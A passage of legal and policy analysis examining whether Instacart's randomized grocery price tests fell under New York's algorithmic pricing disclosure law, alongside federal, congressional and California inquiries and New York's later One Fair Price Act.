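- An algorithm sets the price.
- The algorithm uses personal data.
- The company shows the price to a consumer in New York "using personal data specific to such consumer."

Instacart would have difficulty disputing that it did business in New York or used an algorithm. James's office told the company that the Act applies to anyone offering goods or services to consumers in the state, according to Reuters' *Amidst uncertainty from FTC, states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing* (2026). The Act's definition of an algorithm requires only a set of rules, and a program that draws a random number and looks up a price follows one.

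Instacart's best argument about who set the price is that the retailers did, since they decided whether to run tests. The state can reply that a grocer who approves a range of prices has not chosen the one a particular customer sees. That reply is persuasive unless the contracts show that grocers approved every test price and how to assign it to customers. Instacart has no comparable argument for Target, because it chose the markup on Target's products itself.

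Instacart could also argue that its test prices did not fluctuate "dependent on conditions," but a court would probably side with the state on this point. In ordinary speech, a price fluctuates when it changes over time, and a customer who saw eggs at $4.79 throughout a test saw no change. It is also odd to call chance a condition. But the Act would miss most personalized pricing if only changes over time counted, and the tests probably changed prices over time as well, as Eversight's patented method does.

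The Act is hard to apply to randomized price tests because it mentions personal data twice. Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026) describes two steps, in which a business first sets a price with personalized algorithmic pricing and then offers the product to a consumer using data specific to her. A store nearly always uses a logged-in customer's account to show her a price, but it may have set that price without using any information about her.

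The state's best argument is that the algorithm only has to "use" personal data. The definition does not require the data to raise the price, reveal anything sensitive or predict what the customer will pay. Instacart's best argument rests on the law's purpose. The New York Attorney General told the appeals court that the Act is meant to make consumers more aware of sellers who charge "a price based on personalized consumer data." A randomly assigned price does not fit that description. Proskauer warns that much of companies' risk may depend on how broadly the state interprets "uses personal data."

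### Five ways to price a carton of eggs

If software tests prices of $4.59 and $4.79 for a dozen eggs at a Brooklyn grocery store, the Act may require a notice, depending on how the software assigns those prices to shoppers.

The simplest way to randomize prices is to draw a new one at every page view. The software keeps no record of what it showed the shopper. It uses no personal data to set the price, so the Act requires no notice, even though two neighbors can see prices 20 cents apart.

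Instacart's tests almost certainly did not work this way. If they had, a customer could have seen eggs at $4.59 on the product page and $4.79 in her cart, and the company could not have told which price persuaded her to buy. The price groups in the study also suggest that one assignment applied across many products.

*A random draw linked to an account or device* is much harder to classify. On a shopper's first visit, the software draws a number, assigns her to group B, which sees a price of $4.79, and saves the group with her account number. When she returns, it looks up the account and shows her $4.79 again. If she isn't logged in, it can save the group in a cookie, a small file on her phone or computer.

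Some testing programs recalculate a shopper's group each time instead of storing it. They combine the account number with the name of the test, scramble the result into a number from 0 to 99, and show the lower price to anyone with a number below 50. The same account always produces the same number, so the shopper keeps the same price. Instacart has not disclosed which method it used. Subscription Insider notes that most testing frameworks use data linkable to a consumer or device to assign people to versions and keep them there.

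The state can argue that personal data includes anything linkable to a consumer or device. That covers an account number, and also the label "group B" once the software stores it beside that number. The software reads this data and shows the customer a price of $4.79. The state's case is stronger if the software calculated her group from her account number, because the number was then used directly to calculate her price.

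Instacart can answer that the account number did not meaningfully influence the price, since a different number would have been just as likely to produce $4.59. In the version with a saved label, the random draw set the price and the account only helped the software find it again. The state's reading would also cover prices that people don't usually think of as personalized. For example, a hotel website might raise its rates for everyone as rooms fill up, then use a cookie, which is data linked to a device, to hold a quoted rate for one customer for 20 minutes.

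The wording of the required notice is also a problem for the state, because a shopper who reads that an algorithm set a price "using your personal data" will probably think that something about her affected the price. Judge Rakoff upheld the notice because a seller has to post it only when it is true. If the Act required it beside random prices, retailers would have a better argument that it misleads people. A court could avoid that constitutional problem by reading "uses personal data" narrowly.

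Published readings of the law slightly favor Instacart. Proskauer advises companies to examine "pricing experiments based on consumer-level signals," and a random draw uses no such signal. The National Retail Federation, which was trying to have the law struck down, describes it as covering prices "informed algorithmically by any data linked to the consumer." Even under this broad description, the data must inform the price. Subscription Insider is more cautious and warns that "it's just an experiment" may not be a safe defense.

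A court would more likely than not find that a truly random draw needs no notice, though the question would be closer if the company calculated prices from account numbers. The answer would change if the company used personal data to choose who took part. Suppose the software tested the two prices only on people who had bought eggs three times in the past month. Chance would still decide which of them saw $4.79, but they would be in the test because of their purchase history. Instacart denies using such data to set item prices.

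The Act may or may not cover *assignment by location*. If everyone who orders from the Brooklyn store sees $4.79 and everyone who orders from a store in Queens sees $4.59, the price depends on the store. Most grocery chains already price this way, and the Act probably does not cover it. The app may suggest a store based on the customer's address, but she can choose another one and get its price.

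If the app charges two customers of the Brooklyn store different prices because of their home addresses, the Act very likely applies. An address is easy to link to a person. The Act also excludes location data that taxis use to calculate fares, which would be unnecessary if location data never counted as personal data. Kelley Drye reports that James's office, in its consumer alert, used higher prices based on zip code as an example of a practice that companies must now disclose. The firm also cautions that some price differences that seem to involve personal data may reflect ordinary market factors.

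Instacart has said that its random assignment was based partly on store location. If this means only that it ran separate tests at separate stores, location does not make the prices personalized. If the company also used a customer's address to place her in a test group, the state would have a much stronger case.

A brand's coupon based on purchase history is the clearest case for a notice. Suppose eggs are $4.79 for everyone, but software gives 80 cents off to customers who haven't bought that brand in 60 days. A customer with the coupon sees eggs for $3.99 because of her purchase history, though the company can argue that it sets one price and the coupon is a separate promotion. The Act's exemption for certain lower prices for existing subscribers weakens that argument, because it would have little purpose if the law didn't cover discounts at all.

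Lawyers largely agree that the disclosure law may cover targeted discounts. Proskauer writes that it may apply if the discounts rely on identifiable personal data. Goodwin's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) cites the consumer alert's warning that customized prices are common in apps and loyalty programs, often tied to a supposed discount. Instacart seems to have recognized the risk, since its own notice to New Yorkers mentioned "certain personalized incentives."

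In the last case, the test is over and the store charges *one price for everyone, based on the results*. The eggs now cost $4.79 because that price earned more. The algorithm learned from purchases that the company could once link to individual accounts, so it arguably used personal data, but it did not use data specific to the person now looking at the eggs. Even if she took part in the test, her purchase was one of thousands, and people who never took part pay the same price, so the Act almost certainly requires no notice.

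A company could therefore test prices at random, find that shoppers will accept a higher price, and charge it to everyone without having to post the notice. The Act does little to address the objection that Instacart's tests might raise grocery prices.

### Who has to post the notice

The disclosure duty applies to an entity that sets a personalized price and "directly or indirectly" advertises or displays it. In the coupon example, the grocer set the list price of $4.79. The brand paid for the discount and described the customers it wanted to reach. Instacart's software picked those customers and showed them the price. Each company could claim that one of the others had set the personalized price.

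The Act does not limit the disclosure duty to one company. The word "indirectly" seems to cover a grocer or brand that publishes its price through another company's app. Instacart would have trouble avoiding the duty if its own software assigned the discounts. In practice, only Instacart can put the notice on its screens, so the state has good reason to start with Instacart even if several companies share the duty.

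The company responsible for posting New York's notice can differ between websites, even for the same retailer's products. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) found the notice on Target's own site, where Target sets and displays the prices. It was at the bottom of a pop-up that opens when a customer clicks an icon beside a price. If the marked-up Target prices on Instacart needed a notice, Instacart had to post it.

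### The six weeks at issue

The relevant period for item price tests under the Act runs from November 10 to December 22, 2025, which excludes the study's main tests in September.

The researchers' smaller check in November may fall partly or wholly within the six weeks, but they did not publish its exact date or locations. The state would need Instacart's records to prove that New Yorkers saw test prices during that period.

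The Target tests may have ended too early for the Act to apply. The researchers contacted companies in October and November, and Instacart told them that the tests of Target prices "have now ended." If they ended before November 10, the state cannot use the Act against the tests in which Instacart most clearly set the price.

Some testing may also have continued after December 22. Instacart's notice to New Yorkers still mentioned randomized tests when Godoy reported on it in January. The wording may have been left over from the item tests, but the company's December promise covered item prices, not fees, so Instacart could still have been testing fees. Delivery is a service, and the Act applies to services as well as goods.

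### The right to cure

Instacart stopped its item price tests before it heard from the attorney general, who can sue only if the company "continues to violate" the Act after the deadline in a cease-and-desist letter. In many other lawsuits, stopping the conduct is not enough to end the case, because the company might start again.

Goodwin reads the Act as allowing penalties only after a company has ignored both the letter and a court injunction. The New York Attorney General told the appeals court that she may seek an injunction and penalties "if the violation persists," which would let her seek both in the same case. Under either reading, Instacart would owe nothing under the Act for tests it ended before receiving a letter.

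The state has one possible way around this, because the penalty clause covers any violation that "has occurred." If Instacart ignored a letter about personalized coupons and the state sued, the state could ask the judge to penalize the company for the earlier price tests too. Instacart would reply that this defeats the purpose of a right to cure, since it would never have had a chance to correct the tests. Instacart's reading is the better one, but the wording leaves some room for doubt.

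### New York's other consumer laws

The Act does not limit a company's liability under other laws. Kelley Drye and *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*, by Melcher, Culp and Jones, both point out that this leaves room for claims under New York's general consumer protection law, Section 349 of the General Business Law. Section 349 has long banned deceptive practices, and in December 2025 the state extended it to unfair and abusive ones.

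| Law | In force since | Item price tests | Later promotions and fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Act | November 10, 2025 | Last six weeks only, subject to the right to cure | Covered if personal data helps set the price |
| Ban on deceptive practices | Well before the tests began | Any period, within the time limit for suing | Covered if they mislead shoppers |
| Ban on unfair and abusive practices | February 17, 2026 | Too late | Covered from February 17, 2026 |

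Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed the extension, called the FAIR Business Practices Act, on December 19, 2025, and that it took effect 60 days later. Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) gives the same effective date, February 17, 2026. Instacart had ended its item price tests eight weeks before then. Courts do not normally apply a new kind of liability to conduct that ended before the law took effect, so any claim about the old tests would have to allege deception.

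The procedure for a deception claim is better for the state. Under a March 2026 amendment described in Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026), the attorney general must usually give a company ten calendar days to explain in writing why she should not sue. The company has no right to avoid a suit by fixing the violation, so Instacart could not block one just by pointing out that the tests had stopped.

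The harder part would be proving that anyone was deceived. Consumer Reports' *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025), sent to the Federal Trade Commission, argued that shoppers reasonably assumed everyone was getting the same price. Staying silent about the tests could therefore be deceptive. New York law can treat silence as deceptive when a business withholds important information that only it has. The state's highest court distinguished this from ordinary silence in a 1995 case about a bank that allegedly failed to tell depositors when their savings would stop earning interest.

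Instacart can reasonably answer that it showed customers the price before they paid, and that stores generally do not have to reveal what other people pay. The Disclosure Act itself requires a notice only for prices set with personal data, so it would be surprising if an older, more general law had already required one for every price that varies between shoppers.

The state would have a stronger case if Instacart had told shoppers something false. Instacart's help page, which says that retailers set item prices, may be useful evidence. If the page said this while Instacart was choosing Target's markup, the company misinformed customers about who had set the price. Instacart also told the study's researchers that it was "always transparent about pricing," although it had assured retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment. That statement may be less useful because it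 was made to researchers, and a deception claim needs something that could mislead customers.

Shoppers can also bring their own lawsuits over deceptive practices, though they would have to show that they were harmed. When the standard price of eggs was $4.69, a shopper who paid $4.79 lost ten cents and one who paid $4.59 saved ten cents.

The conflicting "original" prices are a better basis for a deception claim, because each crossed-out price is a statement about how much the customer is saving. Federal guidance quoted in Consumer Reports' letter says a former price should be one at which the seller genuinely offered the product "on a regular basis for a reasonably substantial period of time." Consumer Reports conceded that each of the three crossed-out prices for saltines in Seattle could technically have been a real former price.

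A price that only a small share of customers had seen is a weak basis for advertising a discount. Some volunteers had opened their accounts that day, so the store had never offered them an earlier price. The seller might defend the advertised former price as its usual price, but it would then have to explain why there were three usual prices. New York would also need examples from its own residents, since the saltine prices shown in Seattle did not mislead anyone shopping in New York.

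The newer ban on unfair practices could apply to promotions that continued after February 17, though only the attorney general can bring such a claim, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. The attorney general would have to show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, as Hinshaw explains. Shoppers cannot easily avoid a price difference they don't know about. A small loss to each of many people can also count as a substantial injury.

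When a company gives discounts at random, some people save money and the rest pay the listed price. To prove an injury, the state would probably have to show that the company had raised the listed price first, or that customers who missed the discount would otherwise have paid less. A hidden discount withheld from people who seem willing to pay full price might be easier to challenge. The state could also call it abusive, which in federal consumer finance law includes taking unreasonable advantage of people's lack of understanding.

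### The facts that would decide the matter

Several of these facts are probably in the records that James requested:

- What information the software used to assign a customer to a group. A random number favors Instacart, an account number makes the case closer, and an address or purchase history favors the state.
- Whether Instacart used customers' past behavior to decide who could take part in a test.
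- Who approved the test prices, and whether a grocer could change or reject a price before customers saw it.
- Which New York stores had tests running between November 10 and December 22, 2025, and when the Target tests ended.
- Whether the store had genuinely charged each crossed-out price, for how long and to how many customers.
- Which personalized offers and fees New Yorkers still see without a notice. These matter most for a penalty under the Disclosure Act, because Instacart can still be violating the Act after a deadline to correct them.

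## Federal and other state inquiries into Instacart's pricing

Officials other than James have also asked Instacart how it sets prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, asked about Instacart's pricing tools in 2025 and sent the company a broader order in October 2026. Members of Congress have written to the company, and California has begun an inquiry into the use of personal data in pricing. Antitrust officials will also review DoorDash's plan to buy Instacart.

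### The FTC's questions in December 2025

No federal law requires a notice beside a price set by an algorithm. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. On December 16, 2025, a week after the shopper study came out, Consumer Reports asked the agency to investigate Instacart under Section 5 and attached a petition with 41,990 signatures.

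The next day, Godoy reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Sending one does not mean the agency has concluded that a company broke the law. One of Godoy's two sources said the agency wanted information about Eversight. Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading.

On December 18, the FTC announced a $60 million settlement with Instacart over other conduct. The FTC alleged that Instacart advertised free delivery while charging a mandatory service fee, promised full satisfaction but usually gave unhappy customers only a small credit, and enrolled people in paid Instacart+ memberships without their informed consent. Instacart denied wrongdoing.

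The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed on January 13, bars Instacart from misrepresenting delivery costs or refund rights and requires it to get express consent before charging for a membership that renews automatically. The order does not mention price tests. Instacart could violate it by misleading customers about the total cost of a purchase, but not simply by charging two customers different prices for the same eggs.

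Instacart says the pricing questions were part of the investigation that led to this settlement, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart settles with FTC over deceptive practices* (2025). Customer Experience Dive reported that the company also said it knew of no other pending FTC investigation. If Instacart is right on both points, the FTC asked about Eversight, made no allegations about it and closed the matter.

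The FTC has not confirmed this account. Its spokesperson declined to say whether it would open a separate pricing investigation, but said the agency was "disturbed by what we have read in the press." Instacart told investors that settlement talks over its marketing and memberships began in July 2025, two months before the volunteers shopped for the study. Godoy's report did not date the demand, so the FTC may have asked about Eversight before the study or because of it. The law firm Mintz (2025) says the demand came shortly after the study. Another firm, Alston & Bird (2025), still treated further FTC action on pricing as an open question five days after the settlement.

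The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the price tests since then. The settlement would not prevent one, because it resolved only the matters in dispute in that lawsuit. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It had stronger remedies in the membership case because it also accused Instacart of violating a federal law on online subscriptions, which would not apply to the price tests.

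### A proposed federal disclosure policy

The *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) explains when the agency would consider personalized pricing illegal. Congress has not given the FTC the power to ban the practice outright. But the agency considers personalizing a price without telling shoppers likely to be unfair or deceptive if they reasonably expect that the price does not depend on their data. In one of its examples, a grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because data shows that several children live in her home.

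The FTC wants businesses to disclose the basis for a personalized price and the types of data behind it. The sentence required by New York's Disclosure Act includes neither, so a store could comply with the act and still fall short of the federal policy.

The policy covers prices based on personal data, so it does not directly address a random price test, but its reasoning could apply to one. The FTC assumes that people looking at a product online expect to see the same price as anyone else. A random test also violates that expectation, and a shopper who doesn't know about it has less reason to check another store. Instacart could argue that a difference of a few cents would not have changed the shopper's decision, but that argument is weaker for the 23% gaps in the study.

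The statement would not bind companies or courts, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case. The agency would have more power to impose penalties if a company broke a formal rule. In April 2026, it announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it was considering a rule for online food and grocery delivery, but that proposal concerns fees, not item prices.

### The October 2026 orders

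On October 28, 2026, the FTC announced a study of personalized pricing and pay (*FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry*, 2026). It sent orders to Instacart, DoorDash, Target, Walmart, Uber, Lyft, Delta, United and JetBlue. The commissioners approved the orders 2-0, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Orders 9 Companies to Explain Personalized Pricing* (2026).

The FTC wants to know whether the price of the same product or service varies from person to person based on factors such as loyalty program membership or an analysis of personal data. It also asked the delivery and ride-hailing companies for the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind their prices and workers' pay. A driver's pay offer might depend on how she uses her phone or which offers she has accepted before. Smalley (2026) reported in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC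 referred to analysis by "superintelligence algorithms," though ordinary regression can do much of this analysis.

The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. In such a study, the agency collects comparable information from several companies and usually produces a report. It cannot penalize Instacart through the study, but it could use what it learns to open an enforcement investigation into whether the company broke the law. That investigation could end in a lawsuit or a settlement.

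The companies still have to answer, and the FTC can go to court if one refuses. Each has 45 days from receiving its order, so no answer was due before December 12, 2026. Instacart's answers will cover the old item price tests only if the agency asked about 2025 as well as current practices.

The choice of companies could help the FTC understand the Target tests because the agency could compare their accounts, which nobody outside the two companies has been able to do. Target can describe the prices it published, and Instacart can describe the markup it added and how it decided which customers would pay more.

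A similar FTC study shows that the public may learn little. In July 2024, under its previous chair, Lina Khan, the agency sent orders to eight companies, including the consulting firms McKinsey and Accenture. Its *Order to File a Special Report* set the same 45-day deadline. Khan released preliminary findings in January 2025, days before she left. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, closed the study and said he would not release the full findings, although he had written a statement supporting the study when it began.

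The FTC now says it learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from the 2024 study because it had questioned "middlemen" that sold pricing tools. The criticism of the design is fair, and retailers had made much the same complaint. Asking the companies that charge the prices should produce better evidence, but the agency does not have to publish it.

### Letters from Congress

Members of Congress reacted to the shopper study within days. Senator Klobuchar's office (2025) wrote to Ferguson on December 17 about what it called Instacart's "dynamic pricing strategy." Senator Chuck Schumer asked the FTC to require "a prominent on-screen label" whenever a company places shoppers in a price test. His proposed label would apply to random tests, which New York's law probably doesn't cover.

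Garcia, the House Oversight Committee's senior Democrat, sent his letter to Rogers, Instacart's chief executive, the same month. Instacart had called the price differences negligible, and the committee's Democrats replied that the company could not speak for the families who had to pay them.

Instacart's 2025 annual report partly answers Garcia's question about who gets the extra revenue from markups. Depending on the contract, the company may earn a percentage of the goods' value, a fee for each transaction or a license fee for its technology. It may also keep the difference between what the customer pays and what it pays the retailer. It has not disclosed which terms applied to the retailers that ran tests.

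James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry on March 5, 2026, with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft, Expedia and Booking Holdings. The committee requested the names of the ten retail partners. They could represent a small part of Instacart's business or most of it, depending on which retailers they are, because its three largest retailers accounted for about 43% of the value of goods ordered through the company in 2025.

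Neither Instacart nor the committee appears to have published the company's answers to Comer or Garcia. In a September 9 letter to Ferguson, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that its work had "reinforced our concern" that people often cannot tell whether their data affects a price. Comer did not quote any company's answers in the letter. He asked the FTC to brief his staff by September 16 on its pricing policy and any open pricing investigations. If that briefing took place, it has not led to a public answer about Instacart.

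Comer's committee can subpoena records and publish them, but it cannot fine a company for its prices. Garcia leads the committee's minority, so he cannot issue a subpoena on his own. The committee's inquiry will end with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless the next committee continues it.

### California's sweep

On January 27, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that his office was sending letters to businesses with a large online presence, including grocery companies. He asked how they used shopping history, location and other personal data to set prices, and whether they had run pricing experiments. He did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Instacart, which is based in San Francisco, received a letter.

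Bonta relied on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which limits a company's use of personal data to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it collected the data for, or for another disclosed purpose that fits the context. For example, if a customer gives a grocery app her address for delivery and the company uses it to estimate how much she would pay for eggs, that use may be one she could not reasonably have expected.

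The required notice would make that price comply with New York's Disclosure Act, but a notice might not be enough in California, because the state can challenge the use of the data itself.

California's approach is less helpful against random tests, because using an account number to keep a customer's price the same between visits is a modest use of personal data. As in New York, the state would have a better case if a company used purchase history to choose people for a test. California can seek civil penalties of roughly $2,700 for each violation and $8,000 for each intentional one, and it no longer has to give companies a chance to correct violations first.

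### Private lawsuits

In its annual report for 2025, Instacart does not name any private lawsuit over the price tests, though it might leave out a small one.

The law firm Kahn Swick & Foti advertises an "investigation" of Instacart, citing the FTC settlement and the reported questions about Eversight. Law firms use such notices, which can be mistaken for lawsuits, to find shareholders who might become clients. A shareholder suit would concern the conduct of Instacart's directors or what they told investors, not what customers paid for groceries.

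Instacart's terms of service require customers to take most disputes to individual arbitration, a private process in which a claim over a few cents is rarely worth the cost. A claim is worth more under New York's law on deceptive practices, which lets a shopper who proves an injury recover at least $50. Lawyers can also file many arbitration claims at once. Instacart already faces thousands of individual claims over its workers' employment status, some of them in arbitration.

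### DoorDash's agreement to buy Instacart

DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion on October 29, 2026, a day after the FTC announced orders to both companies. Companies planning a merger this large must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, while one of the two agencies reviews the deal. That agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents and data, and the companies then cannot complete the merger until they have complied and a further waiting period has passed.

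The legal test is whether the merger may substantially reduce competition. Instacart's price experiments could provide useful evidence. In this invented example, Instacart raises its prices for a random group of customers and loses 1,000 orders. DoorDash gains 400 of them, and the rest go to other stores and apps or are never placed. Economists call the 40% that moved to DoorDash the *diversion ratio*:

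diversion ratio = orders gained by DoorDash ÷ orders lost by Instacart

Suppose a price increase loses Instacart 1,000 orders, 400 of which move to DoorDash. Before a merger of the two companies, Instacart loses the profit on all 1,000. After it, the combined company keeps some profit on the 400, so the increase costs it less. The larger the share of lost orders that move to DoorDash, the stronger the case that the merger would raise prices. Tests of one product's price may reveal little about this share, since a shopper who thinks one jam is too expensive will often choose another. Tests of delivery fees or of the markup across a whole store would be more informative.

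Investigators could also ask who controls markups, whether DoorDash plans to resume price tests, and whether combining restaurant and grocery orders would make it easier to estimate what each customer will pay. Grocers' ability to leave a delivery company matters because it limits the fees the company can charge them.

The reviewing agency can accept the deal, negotiate conditions or sue to block it. James can also sue under federal antitrust law.

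The December settlement binds Instacart's successors, so it would still apply if the company were sold. For ten years, Instacart must notify the FTC within 14 days of any merger or sale that could affect its duties under the order.

### How the inquiries compare with New York's

All of these authorities can force companies to hand over information, but they differ in what they can do with it:

| Inquiry | What the public may learn | Possible result |
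|---|---|---|
| New York attorney general | Usually little before a lawsuit or settlement | Injunction and up to $1,000 per violation under the Disclosure Act, after a chance to correct it |
| FTC investigation | Usually little before a lawsuit or settlement | Injunction, with money available in some cases |
| FTC market study | A report, if the agency publishes one | No direct penalty |
| House Oversight Committee | Letters, testimony and records it chooses to release | No direct penalty, though Congress could change the law |
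| California attorney general | Usually little before a lawsuit or settlement | Injunction and civil penalties |
| Merger review | Usually little unless an agency sues or negotiates conditions | Conditions or a lawsuit to block the deal |

The FTC can examine Instacart's practices nationwide. It would have to prove that Instacart misled customers in a way that was likely to affect their decisions. Unlike New York under the Disclosure Act, it does not need to show that personal data set the price.

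The FTC cannot legally publish companies' trade secrets or confidential commercial information, so even a thorough report on the nine companies' pricing might not reveal how Instacart divided its customers into groups.

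## New York's move from disclosure to a ban

On March 16, 2026, about two months after her office wrote to Instacart, James rallied support for two bills that she called the One Fair Price Package. The One Fair Price Act would ban personalized pricing, which the bill calls surveillance pricing, in most businesses. The Protecting Consumers and Jobs from Discriminatory Pricing Act would ban it in large food stores and pharmacies and prohibit them from using electronic shelf labels. At that stage, the package gave people the right to sue companies themselves, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance Based Pricing in State AGs Crosshairs* (2026).

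The legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on June 4, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). The Senate approved the shelf-label bill twice, but it failed because the Assembly ended its session without voting on it.

The New York State Senate's *Protecting Consumers and Jobs from Discriminatory Pricing Act* (2025) would have banned the labels in pharmacies of any size and in stores of more than 10,000 square feet that mainly sell food. It would also have covered stores of more than 85,000 square feet that use a tenth of their sales floor for groceries. The maximum fine would have been $10,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

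The United Food and Commercial Workers union argued that stores could use electronic shelf labels to raise prices instantly and to employ fewer people. Stores replied that the labels only save them from changing paper tags by hand. The stores have the better argument on personalized pricing, because a shelf label shows the same price to everyone standing in front of it.

Campbell reports that Instacart lobbied hard against both bills. The company makes electronic shelf labels, so the failed bill threatened one of its products. The bill that passed could restrict the targeted promotions Instacart kept when it ended its price tests.

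### Which version passed

Lawmakers rewrote the One Fair Price Act twice in May, and published accounts mix up the versions. FastDemocracy's *Prohibits the use of surveillance pricing*, a page that tracks the Senate bill, dates version A to May 6 and version B to May 27. The legislature passed version B. The law firm Wilson Sonsini identifies that version by number in WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026), and the penalties Campbell reported after the vote match it. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9349--B* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8623--B* (2025) contain the same provisions. Both carry the year lawmakers introduced the bill.

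Version A, the New York State Senate's *S. 8623--A* (2025), was tougher in several ways. It required any company to disclose when it used an algorithm to change a price more than once in 24 hours. It let cities enforce the law and let the state take a company's profits from a violation if they exceeded the ordinary fine. It also applied the remedies of Section 349, the general consumer protection law, which lets shoppers sue.

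None of this is in version B, but WSGR Data Advisor describes the disclosure duty and the profits penalty as part of the bill that passed. The mistake is understandable, because version B still defines "dynamic pricing" but no longer uses the term in any rule. The sponsor's announcement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), links to version A.

### What the ban would change

The One Fair Price Act would rewrite section 349-a, the part of the General Business Law that contains the Disclosure Act. It would remove the requirement for a notice in capital letters and prohibit most of the prices that now require one.

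| | Disclosure Act | One Fair Price Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Price set with personal data | Legal with a notice | Illegal |
| Discount based on personal data | Probably needs a notice, with an exception for some subscribers | Legal only if it fits a listed category |
| Delivery fee based on the customer's address | Probably needs a notice | Legal if she knowingly gave the address and it is used to calculate distance and time |
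| Exempt businesses | Insurers and many financial institutions | Insurers, and lenders when they assess credit |
| Before the state can sue | Cease-and-desist letter and time to correct the violation | Five days' notice |
| Maximum penalty | $1,000 per violation | $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one |
| Money for shoppers | None | Restitution and damages where appropriate |
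| Private right to sue | No | No |
| Start date | November 10, 2025 | 180 days after the bill becomes law |

The bill's definition of *surveillance pricing* covers a price that comes at least partly from an algorithm that "uses personal data to offer different prices" to people buying the same thing. Unlike the Disclosure Act, it does not require the price to fluctuate "dependent on conditions." A company could therefore no longer argue that the law doesn't apply because each customer's price stays the same.

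Companies could not set or advertise personalized prices, or collect, use, keep or sell personal data in order to set them. The data ban could apply before anyone sees a personalized price, for example if a grocer tested prices at random but recorded each buyer's household size, intending to charge large families more later.

The bill is more lenient toward companies that supply pricing technology. It exempts a *service provider*, which acts on behalf of another business, unless the provider shows "reckless disregard" of that business's illegal conduct. Instacart could rely on this exemption when it runs a grocer's own online shop. This would be harder on its own app, especially under an arrangement like the one it had for Target's products, where Instacart chose the markup.

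The changes to enforcement are as important as the ban. A company could no longer avoid a penalty by correcting a violation after receiving a letter from the attorney general, or by stopping before she sent one. The bill still does not define what counts as one violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 customers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be almost $200 million, compared with $10 million under the Disclosure Act. The attorney general could also write regulations to fill gaps.

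Shoppers could not sue under the new law. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026), Garofalo, who had applauded the Instacart inquiry, called the removal of that right unfortunate and urged the governor to restore it. Without that right, enforcement depends on how many cases the attorney general's office has the staff and will to bring. But the office could win restitution for shoppers who each lost only a few cents, most of whom would not sue on their own.

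The ban might be weaker than the Disclosure Act on location data. The bill excludes this data from its definition of personal data if the customer knowingly provided it and the company uses it "to assess local supply and demand conditions." A grocery app might argue that this lets it charge more for eggs delivered to neighborhoods where demand is high. James's office has said that higher prices based on zip code need a notice under the present law, but under the new one the app might be able to charge them without notice. A court could reject that reading, since measuring demand in a neighborhood is different from using one customer's address to set her price. In its *Memorandum in Support of A9349B and S8623B* (2026), Consumer Reports endorsed the bill but asked for tighter wording on location.

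### Randomized price tests under the ban

The ban probably would not cover a price test that assigns prices to customers at random. Suppose a grocer in Queens wants to know whether a bag of coffee would sell nearly as well at $10 as at $9, so its software randomly shows each customer one of the two prices. This fits most of the definition, because an algorithm is offering different customers different prices for the same coffee, but the software does not use personal data to choose each customer's price.

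The bill prohibits software from using purchase histories to offer different prices, such as $10 to people who buy coffee every week and $9 to everyone else. It very likely also prohibits a test that randomly shows weekly coffee buyers either $9 or $10 and always shows everyone else $9, because purchase history determines who can be charged $10.

As under the Disclosure Act, a test is harder to classify if the software saves each customer's price with her account. James could argue that reading the saved price uses personal data, and that the bill covers prices set even "in part" by an algorithm that uses such data. The grocer could answer that only random assignment made the prices different.

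The grocer's answer is somewhat stronger under this bill than under the Disclosure Act. The Act's definition covers an algorithm that "uses personal data," without specifying a purpose, while the bill's definition requires the algorithm to use the data "to offer different prices." This wording helps the grocer less if the software calculates each price from an account number. The bill also removes the notice that the present law requires, so the grocer would lose one of its best arguments, that the notice would mislead people about a random price.

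Supporters have described the bill more broadly than its wording justifies. In her March announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2026), James said that shoppers should be able to trust "that they are seeing the same prices as everyone else," but the bill would not guarantee this. Consumer Reports described the Instacart tests at length when it asked lawmakers to vote yes, though the study it cited found no evidence that personal data had affected prices. If Instacart's account of its tests is accurate, the company could probably have run them under the ban.

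Lawmakers could have covered random tests by requiring a store to show everyone the same price for the same item at the same time. In December 2025, Instacart promised roughly this, but the One Fair Price Act would not make the promise binding.

### Which discounts would survive

The Business Council of New York State says it agrees that companies should not use personal data to charge anyone more than the standard price. It objects that the bill would also stop them from charging less. Its flyer, *The No Discounts for New Yorkers Acts* (2026), lists about a dozen threatened offers, from birthday coupons to personalized challenges in a coffee chain's rewards program. But the flyer concerns version A, and lawmakers added several exceptions in version B. The flyer also quotes a clause requiring "uniform pricing benefits" for all loyalty members that appears in neither version.

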